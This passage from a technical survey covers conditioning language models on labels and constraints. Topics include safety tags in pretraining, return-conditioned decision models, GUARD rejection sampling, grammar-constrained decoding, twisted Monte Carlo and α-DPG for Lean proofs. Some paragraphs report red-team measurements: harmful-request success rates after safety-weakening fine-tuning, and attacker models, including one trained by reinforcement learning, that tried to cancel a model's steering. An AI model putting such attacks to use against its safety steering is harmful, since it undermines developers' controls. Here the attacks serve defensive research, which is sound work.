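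Maini and colleagues tested the models on harmful requests after fine-tuning them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. About 8% of the requests succeeded against the model with tags in its pretraining data, compared with about 30% when only the instruction-tuning data had tags. The pretraining data with tags probably also included rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Without tags, these additions reduced the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the tags can't account for the whole difference. Pretraining only on the safest text raised the rate to 43.8%, which Maini and colleagues attribute to the model never having learned to recognise unsafe text.

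In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they added the tags and other safety data to a training run of 600 billion tokens. Starting immediately gave the safest results with the tag-based search, but with ordinary sampling it was often better to wait until 20% or 60% of the tokens had passed. The tag-based search always gives the same response to the same prompt, so it steers a model toward safe text without preserving variety.

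Labels can also come after the text. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the model learns to write a safety label after each segment and to stop if that label is "unsafe". This makes the model check its own output, but the label doesn't influence the segment it describes.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, replaced the two labels with 844 features of the upcoming text, which a separate part of the network reads. Their reason is that an ordinary model has to guess the features from the earlier text:

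p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, f) · p(f | text)

The sum is over possible features f. Whoever writes the earlier text can influence the last factor, so a few sentences in the style of an internet forum can make the model continue in that style. When the developer supplies f, the last factor disappears. The earlier text still affects the next token, but it no longer determines which features the model conditions on.

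Their 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its steering strength when another language model added text to the prompt to try to cancel the steering. Two stronger models steered by prompt kept 26% and 19%. However, an older model of similar size kept 85% after fine-tuning on the same steered conversations with an instruction in the prompt, so training on such conversations may explain much of the gain. The separate channel helped more clearly against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated the steering for 2 of 37 concepts, compared with 21 of 47 for the older model.

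These tests measured whether a concept was present and whether the text was fluent, but not whether texts with the concept kept their relative probabilities. Castillo and colleagues also spliced pieces of different documents together to make the model rely more on the features, so the model didn't learn the distribution of ordinary documents. They trained for almost ten passes over the same labelled data, and estimate that labelling enough text to train in a single pass instead would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

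Labels can even help keep an unwanted trait out of a model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a model on responses that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and put "You always speak in Spanish" before each one. Without that instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in English but still used capitals. Every training example included the instruction, so even learning the data perfectly wouldn't determine how the model responds without it. That depends on how the model generalises.

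### When the label depends on luck

Researchers have used the same method to train models that make decisions. They collect records of past behaviour, label each with the total reward it earned (its return), and train a model to predict the actions given the label. To get good behaviour, they give the model a high return as the label.

Suppose half the records show a gamble that pays 100 with a 10% chance and nothing otherwise, and the other half show a safe choice that always pays 50. Bayes' rule gives the model's choice when it is asked for 100:

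p(gamble | 100) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The model always gambles, because every record with a payoff of 100 shows a winning gamble. It can reproduce the decision to gamble but not the win, which still happens only 10% of the time, so it earns 10 on average when it could have earned 50. More data wouldn't help, because the model has learned the records perfectly.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, proved when such a request is reliable. The probabilities of what follows each of the model's actions must be the same in the records with the requested outcome as in all the records. The gamble fails this test because it wins 10% of the time overall but 100% of the time in the records with a payoff of 100.

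Asking for 50 would solve the problem here, but in other cases no request works. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the only returns are 0 and 1. With illustrative numbers, a good action wins 90% of the time but appears in 10% of the records, and a bad action wins 10% of the time but appears in 90%. Wins with each action therefore make up 9% of all records. A model asked for a return of 1 chooses each action half the time and wins half the time, although always choosing the good action would win 90% of the time.

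They also proved a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the requested one, given unlimited data:

shortfall ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

Here ε is the largest chance that an action has an unusual outcome, α is the share of records with the requested return, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If outcomes are fully predictable, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested return, as long as the request stays consistent as rewards come in.

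With limited data, rare returns remain a problem even in a predictable world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task of H steps in which every requested return that leads to the better first action appears in fewer than one in 10^(H/2) records. With 20 steps, that is fewer than one in ten billion. Methods that estimate the value of each step can combine good steps from different records, so they don't need a complete record of success.

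Luck can affect a label that depends on later events or on what another person writes, as in a conversation, but not one that depends only on the model's own text, as in the toxicity experiment. For example, if developers label forecasts as good when they come true, some reckless guesses will get the good label, and asking the model for good forecasts will produce more of them.

One remedy is to label each record with the average return of similar behaviour instead of its own return. In the gambling example, every gamble gets the label 10 and every safe choice gets 50, so asking for the highest label gives the safe choice. ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, groups the records automatically. It is trained so that a record's group indicates which actions the record contains, but not how the world happened to respond. The table compares ESPER with labels based on each record's own return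 and with CQL, a reinforcement learning method that estimates values. The highest possible average score is 1.

| Task | Own return | ESPER | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random-moving or otherwise unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used a similar remedy for robots in *π*0.6*. They trained a network to estimate how long a robot would take to finish its task, and labelled an action as positive if progress over the next few steps was sufficiently better than the network predicted. The labels used the network's estimate in place of what happened in the rest of the attempt, so later luck didn't affect them. They then trained the robot model on all its labelled experience, including failures. On some of the hardest tasks, including folding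 laundry and making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

Amin and colleagues also show how to go beyond plain conditioning. They multiply an action's original probability by

(p(action | positive) / p(action))^w

With w = 1, the result is the ordinary conditional distribution. A larger w more strongly favours actions that are likely to be improvements. If one action has a 90% chance of being an improvement and another has a 50% chance, w = 1 multiplies the first action's probability relative to the second's by 1.8, and w = 3 multiplies it by 5.8. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, describes a related technique that compares the model's predictions under the positive and negative labels and exaggerates the difference. Both techniques preserve less of the original distribution in order to get better actions.

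### Does conditioning keep more variety?

In late 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether conditioning on human ratings preserves variety better than reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Proponents of conditioning argued that a model trained on rated text is still trained to match the whole range of texts with a given rating, whereas RLHF with a small KL penalty concentrates the model's output on the highest-scoring texts.

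Conditioning also lets a developer ask for a high rating that people's own writing regularly receives, which leaves the model limited room to exploit the raters' mistakes. Supporters accepted that matching a whole distribution is harder than finding a few high-scoring outputs, and that performance might suffer.

Critics replied that a model could collapse without reinforcement learning. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) originally blamed RLHF for the lack of variety in OpenAI's text-davinci-002. According to a later correction, OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model to imitate human demonstrations and model outputs that raters scored 7 out of 7. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that collapse was more common in this model than in an RLHF model, and that some RLHF models had more varied outputs than their base models.

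This shows that collapse can happen without reinforcement learning, but text-davinci-002 is a poor test of labelled training. It learned only from top-rated text, without labels or lower-rated examples, so its training was closer to filtering. The rated outputs also came from a mix of earlier fine-tuned models, with few if any from a base model. If those models had already lost variety, a model that imitated them perfectly would have lacked it too.

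Hubinger and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL) with a KL penalty as ways of conditioning a model, although they are unsure whether RLHF models are best understood this way. Korbak's *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) likewise presents KL-penalised RL and labelled pretraining as ways of conditioning a model on human preferences. With a suitable reward, penalised RL and labelled pretraining have the same target distribution, so any difference in the variety of outputs comes from how training approaches that target.

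Training on labelled text has a theoretical advantage here because it minimises forward rather than reverse KL, but there is little direct evidence that this matters in practice. Korbak and colleagues tried fine-tuning with a KL penalty in their 2023 experiments but left out the results because they were worse than those of supervised fine-tuning. Their published measurements of variety therefore don't show whether labels preserve it better than a KL penalty does.

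## Hard constraints: rejection sampling and trained proposals

Every fine-tuned or labelled model described so far can produce outputs without the wanted property. Some developers need every output to have it, for example because a database rejects queries with syntax errors. The simplest way to guarantee this is rejection sampling, which draws a sequence from the base model, checks it, and starts again if it fails. Each attempt produces x and passes with probability p0(x)b(x), and the overall probability of passing is Z, so accepted sequences have probability p0(x)b(x)/Z, which is exactly the conditioned target.

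Rejection sampling takes an average of 1/Z attempts per output. That is 3.3 attempts in the two-token example and 10,000 for a property that one base sample in 10,000 has. For rare properties, about one output in 20 takes more than three times the average.

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., ICLR 2025) combines fine-tuning with rejection sampling. Its method, GUARD, first trains a model, called the proposal, to produce outputs with the property more often, and then rejects any outputs that lack it.

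### Why a fine-tuned model needs a filter

Fine-tuning can't completely rule out a forbidden token, and deleting the token during generation doesn't make the changes that the target distribution requires much earlier in the text. Kim and colleagues give the example of banning the word "malaria". Texts that begin "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" should then become less common, because many of them would have continued with the banned word. Deleting the word only when it is about to be generated leaves that beginning as common as before.

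They also proved that no ordinary token-by-token model can match the target in every case, however it is trained, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. For example, a base model might write a logical formula and then assign true or false to each of its variables. The check, which is easy to run, is whether the assignment satisfies the formula. The target therefore contains only formulas that some assignment satisfies.

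A model that matched this target would have to give every unsatisfiable formula zero probability before writing any assignment. Multiplying the model's token probabilities along a formula would then show whether it is satisfiable. This would be fast even for long formulas, but no known method is fast for all formulas. The theorem doesn't rule out a close approximation, and GUARD needs only that from its proposal.

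### One loss for speed and fidelity

Let π be the proposal, A its acceptance rate, and π′ the distribution of its outputs after filtering:

π′(x) = π(x) b(x) / A

Every sequence in the target passes the check, so for these sequences π(x) = A·π′(x). Put this into the forward KL from the target to the proposal:

KL(p*‖π) = average under p* of log[p*(x) / (A·π′(x))]

The factor A comes out of the logarithm:

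KL(p*‖π) = KL(p*‖π′) − log A

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the left side is an upper limit on both. If the proposal is 0.1 nats from the target, its samples pass the check at least 90% of the time, and the distribution of those that pass is at most 0.1 nats from the target. Minimising the forward KL therefore controls both the speed of the sampler and the accuracy of its distribution.

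The table applies the identity to three proposals in the two-token example, where the target has AB and BB in the ratio 2:1. The partly trained proposal gives AA a probability of 0.3, AB 0.5, and BA and BB 0.1 each.

| Proposal | Acceptance rate | AB / BB after filtering | −log A | KL(p*‖π′) | KL(p*‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 67% / 33% | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| Partly trained | 60% | 83% / 17% | 0.511 | 0.082 | 0.593 |
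| Collapsed | 100% | 99.9% / 0.1% | 0 | 1.667 | 1.667 |

The partly trained proposal halves the number of attempts, but the distribution of its filtered outputs is slightly wrong, because a filter can't correct the proportions among sequences that pass. The collapsed proposal never fails the check, but its forward KL is higher than the base model's, so a training run that starts at the base model and lowers the forward KL can't produce it. The base model is the only proposal in the table with perfect fidelity after filtering, so GUARD gives up some accuracy for speed.

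### A required word and a happy ending

In the first experiment, Gemma 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, had to write 30 tokens that included "amazing". About one base sample in 435 did. Kim and colleagues compared several ways to build the proposal:

- **Prompting.** They told the model that the next sentence should contain the word.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** They sampled from the base model and trained on the texts that passed.
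- **Distributional policy gradient.** They used the algorithm from the biography experiments, which learns from the current proposal's samples and weights each one by p0(x)b(x)/π(x).
- **Warm start.** They fine-tuned on passing texts from 10,000 prompted samples before switching to distributional policy gradient.

Prompting gave a high acceptance rate without training, but the filtered texts were far from the target. Supervised fine-tuning stopped improving early. A budget of 800,000 base samples gave it only about 1,840 texts containing the word, whereas distributional policy gradient got more useful samples as the proposal improved. The warm start worked best. It provided plenty of passing texts at the beginning, and the weights then corrected the prompt's bias.

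The best acceptance rate was 41.6%, or about 2.4 attempts per output. The warm-start proposal's filtered outputs diverged from the target by 0.633 nats, so a typical target text had a little over half the probability it should have. This is a fairly good match, although the paper's phrase "almost preserving" the target is generous.

For comparison, a sampler that generates text normally but forces "amazing" as the last token if the word hasn't appeared by then had a divergence of 6.06 nats, almost the same as the unfiltered base model's. Forcing doesn't change the probability of a text in which the word appears earlier, so that probability remains 435 times too low.

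In the second experiment, a GPT-2 model trained on short stories received one of five gloomy openings, such as an uncle who falls ill and can't afford health care. It had to end the story with a sentence that a classifier scored above 0.98 for positive emotion. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Distributional policy gradient again ended closer to the target than supervised fine-tuning, and prompting again matched it poorly.

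The next table shows how similar the outputs were to each other, so lower values mean more variety. Phrase overlap measures how many two-word phrases a text shares with the others, and similarity in meaning is measured by comparing the texts' internal representations in a language model.

| Filtered outputs | Phrase overlap, "amazing" | Similarity in meaning, "amazing" | Phrase overlap, stories | Similarity in meaning, stories |
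|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact target | 0.315 | 0.365 | 0.744 | 0.876 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 0.342 | 0.372 | 0.753 | 0.868 |
| Prompting | 0.438 | 0.488 | 0.827 | 0.956 |

Prompted texts tended to use "amazing" near the start and then have little specific content, while the word appeared fairly evenly throughout the target texts. Prompted stories also turned cheerful too early.

Training a proposal saves compute only if you need many outputs. Plain rejection sampling would turn the same 800,000 samples into about 1,840 exact ones, so GUARD uses less compute only beyond roughly that number, even ignoring the compute for model updates.

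A developer who wants a closer match can reject some of the passing texts that the proposal produces too often. Quasi-rejection sampling keeps a passing text with probability min(1, p*(x)/(c·π(x))), where a larger c gives a better match but more rejections. Kim and colleagues tested this with a deliberately poor proposal, whose filtered outputs were about 2 nats from the target. They halved the divergence with 1.36 times as many samples and cut it to a tenth with almost 10 times as many. A standard Markov chain method needed 10 and 50 times as many for the same reductions. These figures cover only the position of "amazing" in the text, so the full divergence may have fallen less.

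### Masking forbidden tokens

For code and structured data, developers usually avoid rejection altogether by masking, which deletes forbidden tokens at each step and rescales the rest. A parser finds the tokens that would break the grammar. As *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) explains, masking divides the probability of each valid sequence by the total probability of the allowed tokens at every step:

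p0(x) / (α₁ · α₂ · α₃ · …)

In the two-token example, both tokens are allowed at the first step, so α₁ = 1. At the second step only B is allowed, and α₂ is 0.286 after A and 0.333 after B. AB therefore gets 0.2/0.286 = 0.7 and BB gets 0.1/0.333 = 0.3, instead of 2/3 and 1/3. Masking favours sequences whose beginnings would usually have led the base model to break the rules.

The error can be much larger. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they used masking to impose a grammar that allows only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model often starts with 0, after which the grammar allows only 00000.

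Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates the look-ahead factor h from its own earlier samples. Like masking, it starts with h = 1 for every beginning the grammar allows. After each sample, it works backwards through the tokens and lowers h to account for the probability the base model gave to forbidden ones. Suppose the first sample in the two-token example is AB. ASAp then has the correct h for A, 0.286, but still has 1 for B, so the next sample starts with A only 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 40% of the time. After ASAp has also produced BB, A's share rises to the correct value of two thirds.

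Park and colleagues proved that ASAp converges to the target, but convergence can be very slow. They drew 2,000 samples from Mistral 7B for each of 36 problems. An error measure based on the samples' average probability was 45% lower for ASAp than for masking on programs that manipulate strings and 57% lower on programs that manipulate bits, but it was higher on sentence parsing, which had only six problems. On one problem ASAp found the correct program 1,588 times and masking found it 12 times, but on another ASAp found it 69 times and masking 363 times. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, so it is about as slow as rejection sampling when there are many different errors.

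*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* describes CARS, which keeps a similar record but still rejects failures, so it is exact from the first output. If the first attempt in the two-token example starts with A, CARS rules out AA. The next attempt then draws AB, BA or BB in the base model's proportions of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. This doubles the chance of passing to 60% and keeps AB twice as likely as BB.

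CARS improves on simpler rejection methods by ruling out every forbidden token along the way, not just the one that caused the failure. In some tests on files that exercise the database program SQLite, a method that rules out only the failures it has produced still rejected over 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples, while CARS had brought the rate down to 70–95% after 100.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small model to estimate h instead. For each grammar, they draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs from the language model and record whether each is valid. The small model learns to predict validity from the next token and the parser's current state. Multiplying the masked probabilities by its estimates keeps the guarantee and removes much of the distortion. On average, the divergence from the target was 4 to 5 times lower than with masking and about 10 times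 lower than with ASAp. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking, compared with up to 20 times for ASAp.

These methods work well when a parser can detect early that a prefix cannot satisfy the constraint. They help little when the constraint is a required word such as "amazing", because almost any prefix can still be continued to include the word until only a few tokens remain. Estimating h then requires predicting what the base model is likely to write.

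### Resampling partial sequences

Zhao and colleagues train a neural network, the twist function ψ, to estimate h for any beginning. They use it in twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which extends K partial sequences side by side. At each step, a proposal q adds one token to every sequence, and the sequence gets the weight

[p0(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] · ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)

The algorithm then draws K sequences from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, so it tends to copy promising beginnings and drop poor ones.

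In the version of the two-token example where the base model follows A with B only 1% of the time, an exact ψ is 0.01 for A, 0.333 for B, and 0.107 before the first token. If the base model is the proposal, then out of ten sequences, typically seven would start with A and three with B. Each A gets a weight of 0.01/0.107 = 0.093, and each B gets 0.333/0.107 = 3.1. Ten draws in proportion to these weights therefore pick A 6.5% of the time, which is exactly its share in the target.

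At the last token, the real check replaces ψ, so any sequence that fails gets a weight of zero. The earlier values of ψ cancel out when the weights are multiplied together. An inaccurate ψ therefore doesn't change the distribution the method approaches as K grows, but it increases the K needed to get close to that distribution.

The proposal can also use ψ directly by choosing each token in proportion to p0·ψ. In a test on generating stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic, this proposal gave near-exact sampling with a K orders of magnitude smaller than was needed with the base model as the proposal, and resampling made no further difference. The method requires running two networks for every token, according to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025). *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) extends the approach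 to masked diffusion models, which fill in the blanks of a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

### Measuring the distance to the target

The same algorithm can measure how far any fine-tuned model is from its target. Let g(x) be a classifier's probability that x has the property, so that the target is p0(x)g(x)/Z. The two divergences are then

KL(π‖p*) = average under π of log[π(x) / (p0(x)g(x))] + log Z

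KL(p*‖π) = average under p* of log[p0(x)g(x) / π(x)] − log Z

Samples give estimates of both averages, but log Z is unknown. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates Z by averaging the weights at each step, then multiplying all these averages and ψ for the empty sequence together. The estimate of Z is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. For example, if Z is 0.3 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the average logarithm is −1.263, while log 0.3 is −1.204.

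To get an upper bound, Zhao and colleagues include one exact sample from the target among the K sequences and ensure that it survives resampling. This makes larger estimates more common in proportion to their size, so 0.4 now comes up twice as often as 0.2 and the average logarithm rises to −1.147. The true value lies between the two bounds, which get closer together as K grows. Rejection sampling can provide the exact sample, and is practical when the evaluation needs only a few.

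They used these bounds to compare methods on three tasks with small language models. The tasks were to write toxic stories, which can help developers find rare bad behaviour; to write one-star reviews; and to write 15 tokens that led into a given 10-token continuation. Each cell gives the reverse KL and then the forward KL, in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Filling in text |
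|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead with Zhao and colleagues' training method | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Look-ahead with FUDGE's training method | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.9 / 19.9 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |

The methods in the first two rows choose tokens in proportion to p0·ψ but learn ψ differently. FUDGE, the method used to write rhyming couplets, trains ψ to predict whether a text will have the property. Zhao and colleagues instead minimise the forward KL from the target's distribution over the beginnings of texts, separately at each length. Their method came closer to the target on all three tasks.

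On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest reverse KL but a higher forward KL than distributional policy gradient. This is expected, since PPO minimises reverse KL and distributional policy gradient minimises forward KL. The gap in forward KL was much wider when filling in text, but there the methods also trained on different samples. Distributional policy gradient trained on exact target samples, while PPO trained only on its own samples. Exact samples for this task can be taken directly from the base model's output, because the first 15 tokens of any 25-token base sample are an exact target sample given the last 10.

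## Proofs in Lean: keeping the variety of correct answers

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof written in its formal language. A mathematician can have a language model write 256 attempts at a theorem, run them all through Lean and keep any that pass. One correct proof is enough, and wrong attempts only waste computing time. On a hard theorem, success may require an approach the model rarely tries.

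*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) confirmed an earlier finding that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's correct answers. The paper trained a model with GRPO, which samples a group of attempts at each theorem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model proved far more theorems on the first attempt than the original model, but the original proved more when each had 16 or more attempts. The paper attributes this to the direction of the KL divergence that such training minimises, and tests a family of alternatives.

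### The same target by another route

For each theorem, Kruszewski and colleagues target the conditioned distribution p0(x)b(x)/Z, which keeps correct proofs in their original proportions. Lean supplies b(x), and Z is the share of the base model's attempts that are correct.

Training with a verifiable reward and a KL penalty aims for the tilted target instead, but this approaches the conditioned target as β goes to zero. The amount of probability that separates the two is

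e^(−1/β)(1 − Z) / [Z + e^(−1/β)(1 − Z)]

which is the tilted target's chance of producing a wrong proof. If the base model proves a theorem in 10% of attempts, β = 0.1 leaves a chance of 0.04%. If it succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 4.3%.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by one of the co-authors, shows that a developer can choose a success rate μ in place of β. Rearranging the formula gives

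1/β = ln[μ/(1 − μ)] − ln[Z/(1 − Z)]

Reaching a 99% success rate requires β = 0.147 for the first theorem and β = 0.087 for the second, so using the same β for every theorem sets a lower target success rate for the harder ones.

A small β therefore gives the right target, but it also weakens the signal that leads there. In penalised training, each sampled proof in effect earns the pseudo-reward

b(x) − β log[π(x)/p0(x)]

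Suppose the model writes one correct proof 20 times as often as the base model did, and another half as often. At β = 0.1 their rewards are 0.70 and 1.07, so training favours the second. At β = 0.001 the rewards are 0.997 and 1.001, which are so close that the gradient is practically that of plain reward maximisation, which favours the first.

### The case against reverse KL

Penalised training minimises reverse KL. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that this penalises probability on wrong proofs but does little to prevent the loss of whole groups of correct ones. Minimising forward KL instead penalises losing those groups, but allows more probability on wrong proofs.

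Dymetman argues that real models can't match the target exactly, so they must trade off avoiding wrong answers against keeping the target's proportions among correct ones. In Dymetman's example, three of five possible answers are correct, and the target gives them 20%, 44% and 36%. One candidate model keeps these proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on the third correct answer.

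The lopsided candidate scores better than the other under the penalised objective when β is below about 0.064. Forward KL from the target is much lower for the first candidate, at 0.07 nats compared with 0.91. The exact target would beat both at a small enough β, but that doesn't help if training can't reach it. The example shows how collapse could happen, but not that large language models face choices of this kind.

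A developer also can't avoid the problem by directly minimising reverse KL to the conditioned target. Every ordinary language model assigns wrong proofs a nonzero probability, so the divergence is infinite for all of them and can't be used to rank them.

### Between forward and reverse KL

The α-divergences form a continuous range between the two:

D_α(π, p*) = [1 − Σ π(x)^α p*(x)^(1−α)] / [α(1 − α)]

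As α approaches 0, this becomes forward KL, and as α approaches 1, it becomes reverse KL. At α = 0.5 it is a multiple of the squared Hellinger distance, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. For values in between, Kruszewski and colleagues split the divergence into a penalty for wrong proofs and a penalty for wrong proportions among the correct ones. If A is the model's acceptance rate and π′ is its distribution after filtering, then

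D_α(π, p*) = (1 − A^α) / [α(1 − α)] + A^α D_α(π′, p*)

At α = 0, this is the identity GUARD is based on. As α approaches 1, the first term grows without limit while the second stays bounded, so the acceptance rate determines which of two models has the lower divergence.

The paper illustrates this with two correct answers, each with probability 0.5 in the target, and one wrong answer. The table shows the divergence of three models.

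| Model (correct / wrong / correct) | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, often wrong (0.33 / 0.34 / 0.33) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| Lopsided (0.80 / 0.10 / 0.10) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| Nearly collapsed (0.01 / 0.10 / 0.89) | 1.67 | 1.05 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

Forward KL ranks the even model first and the nearly collapsed one last. At α = 0.9, the nearly collapsed model ranks above the even one because it is wrong less often.

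The training method, α-DPG, extends distributional policy gradient, the algorithm used for the biographies, to the whole range. Each sampled proof earns

min{ [p*(x)/π(x)]^(1−α) − 1, 10 }

and training then subtracts the average for the other attempts at the same theorem. Suppose the target gives a routine proof 20% and an unusual one 4%, while the model currently writes the routine proof 80% of the time and the unusual one 1% of the time. The ratio p*/π is 1/4 for the routine proof and 4 for the unusual one.

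| α | Unusual proof | Routine proof | Wrong proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.149 | −0.129 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | −0.0014 | −1 |

With α = 0, the routine proof scores barely higher than a wrong one, because the model already writes it far too often. With α = 0.999, both correct proofs score about 1 higher than a wrong one and differ by only 0.003, so near α = 1 the method is again plain reward maximisation.

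The cap of 10 prevents a few very rare proofs from dominating an update. Without it, training was unstable for α of about 0.5 or less. At α = 0, a proof that should be 100 times as common as it is gets a reward of 10 instead of 99. The cap doesn't move the optimum, since every correct proof has a ratio of 1 once the model matches the target.

Fine-tuning on filtered samples is another special case. When α = 0 and all samples come from the base model, the update is ordinary supervised training on the attempts that Lean accepts.

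### Two hundred theorems

The experiments started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on Lean code, so "base model" here means this fine-tuned version. Kruszewski and colleagues selected about 10,000 solvable problems from Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style mathematics in Lean, and held out 200 for testing. Training ran for 200 steps of 512 attempts each, or roughly ten attempts per theorem.

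They compared α-DPG with several other methods:

- GRPO, ReMax, RLOO and GPG, four ways of maximising the reward, all without a KL penalty.
- GRPO with a strong KL penalty, β = 0.1.
- A rank-based reward, which gives correct proofs more credit if the model considers them unlikely.
- Pass@k training, which rewards the model for finding at least one correct proof in a group of attempts.

The table lists the share of test theorems proved in one attempt and in 256. The last column gives the entropy of the premises, which are the existing theorems that the attempts cite. Higher entropy means more variety in the premises.

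| Method | 1 attempt | 256 attempts | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 4.27 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| Rank-based reward | 67.7% | 86.0% | 3.23 |
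| ReMax | 69.5% | 84.5% | 2.92 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| RLOO | 70.5% | 81.5% | 2.45 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GPG | 71.8% | 81.0% | 2.54 |

All four reward-maximising methods proved fewer theorems than the base model in 256 attempts, as did α-DPG at every tested α from 0.9 up. The rank-based reward fell short by one theorem. A developer can use α to trade success in 256 attempts against success in one, and at most settings α-DPG did at least as well as the alternatives. At α = 0.997, it had the highest single-attempt score in the study, 72.2%, and still proved 83.5% of the theorems in 256 attempts.

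The gain in coverage over the base model is small. The model with α = 0.25 proved seven theorems that the base model missed, and missed three that the base model proved. If each difference were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Some differences are also due to luck in sampling, since a theorem that a model proves in one attempt out of 256 on average has only a 63% chance of being proved at least once in 256 attempts. The evidence for a loss of coverage near reverse KL is stronger. The model with α = 0.999 gained six theorems and lost 16, and the reward-maximising methods show similar drops.

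It is less clear that the direction of the KL divergence caused the loss of variety. GRPO without a KL penalty has no target distribution, so its collapse is weak evidence about reverse KL to a target. The run with β = 0.1 is a fairer test, and it came within two theorems of forward KL at 256 attempts and within about one percentage point at a single attempt. Even that run may not isolate the effect of direction, because GRPO usually puts the K3 estimate in the training loss, where it acts as a forward-KL penalty on each token.

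Both runs also ended far from their targets. With β = 0.1, the tilted target succeeds more than 99% of the time on any theorem that the base model proves in 1% of attempts, and the conditioned target always succeeds, yet both models stayed near 61%. The differences between methods may therefore come from the route that training takes, not from where it would end. Kruszewski and colleagues leave this open and suggest raising α gradually during training as a test. (The next section covers other explanations of lost variety.)

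Coverage also measures the loss of variety only indirectly, because a model that collapsed onto one correct proof of a theorem would still prove that theorem every time. A drop in coverage at 256 attempts means that all the correct proofs of some theorems became rare. One plausible reason is that theorems share techniques. If a routine technique works on easy theorems, training may suppress an unusual one that a hard theorem needs.

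The premise counts fit this account. An entropy of 4.14 corresponds to an even choice among about 63 premises, and GRPO's 2.60 corresponds to about 13. On one theorem the researchers inspected, GRPO wrote the same proof 16 times. However, the counts include premises from wrong attempts, so some of the reduction is what a good filter should produce. Nobody measured whether the correct proofs of a theorem kept their relative probabilities.

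### Estimating the acceptance rate

To calculate p*(x), α-DPG needs each theorem's acceptance rate Z under the base model. It estimates Z by averaging p0(x)b(x)/π(x) over the four attempts it has just sampled, so it needs no extra attempts. Estimating Z from 128 base-model samples per theorem instead brought no clear advantage.

When the ratio p*/π is estimated from only four attempts, the method can correct wrong proportions only if the group contains at least two different correct proofs, which it compares with each other. If only one attempt is correct, the estimated ratio for that proof is always 4, whether the model writes it too often or too rarely. A lone routine proof from the earlier example would then earn 3 at α = 0 instead of −0.75. The estimated ratio can never exceed 4, so the cap of 10 would never apply.

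### Matching a distribution within a group

Two other methods treat a group of sampled answers as if it were the whole space of answers. This makes forward KL easy to calculate, because it becomes a sum over a few terms.

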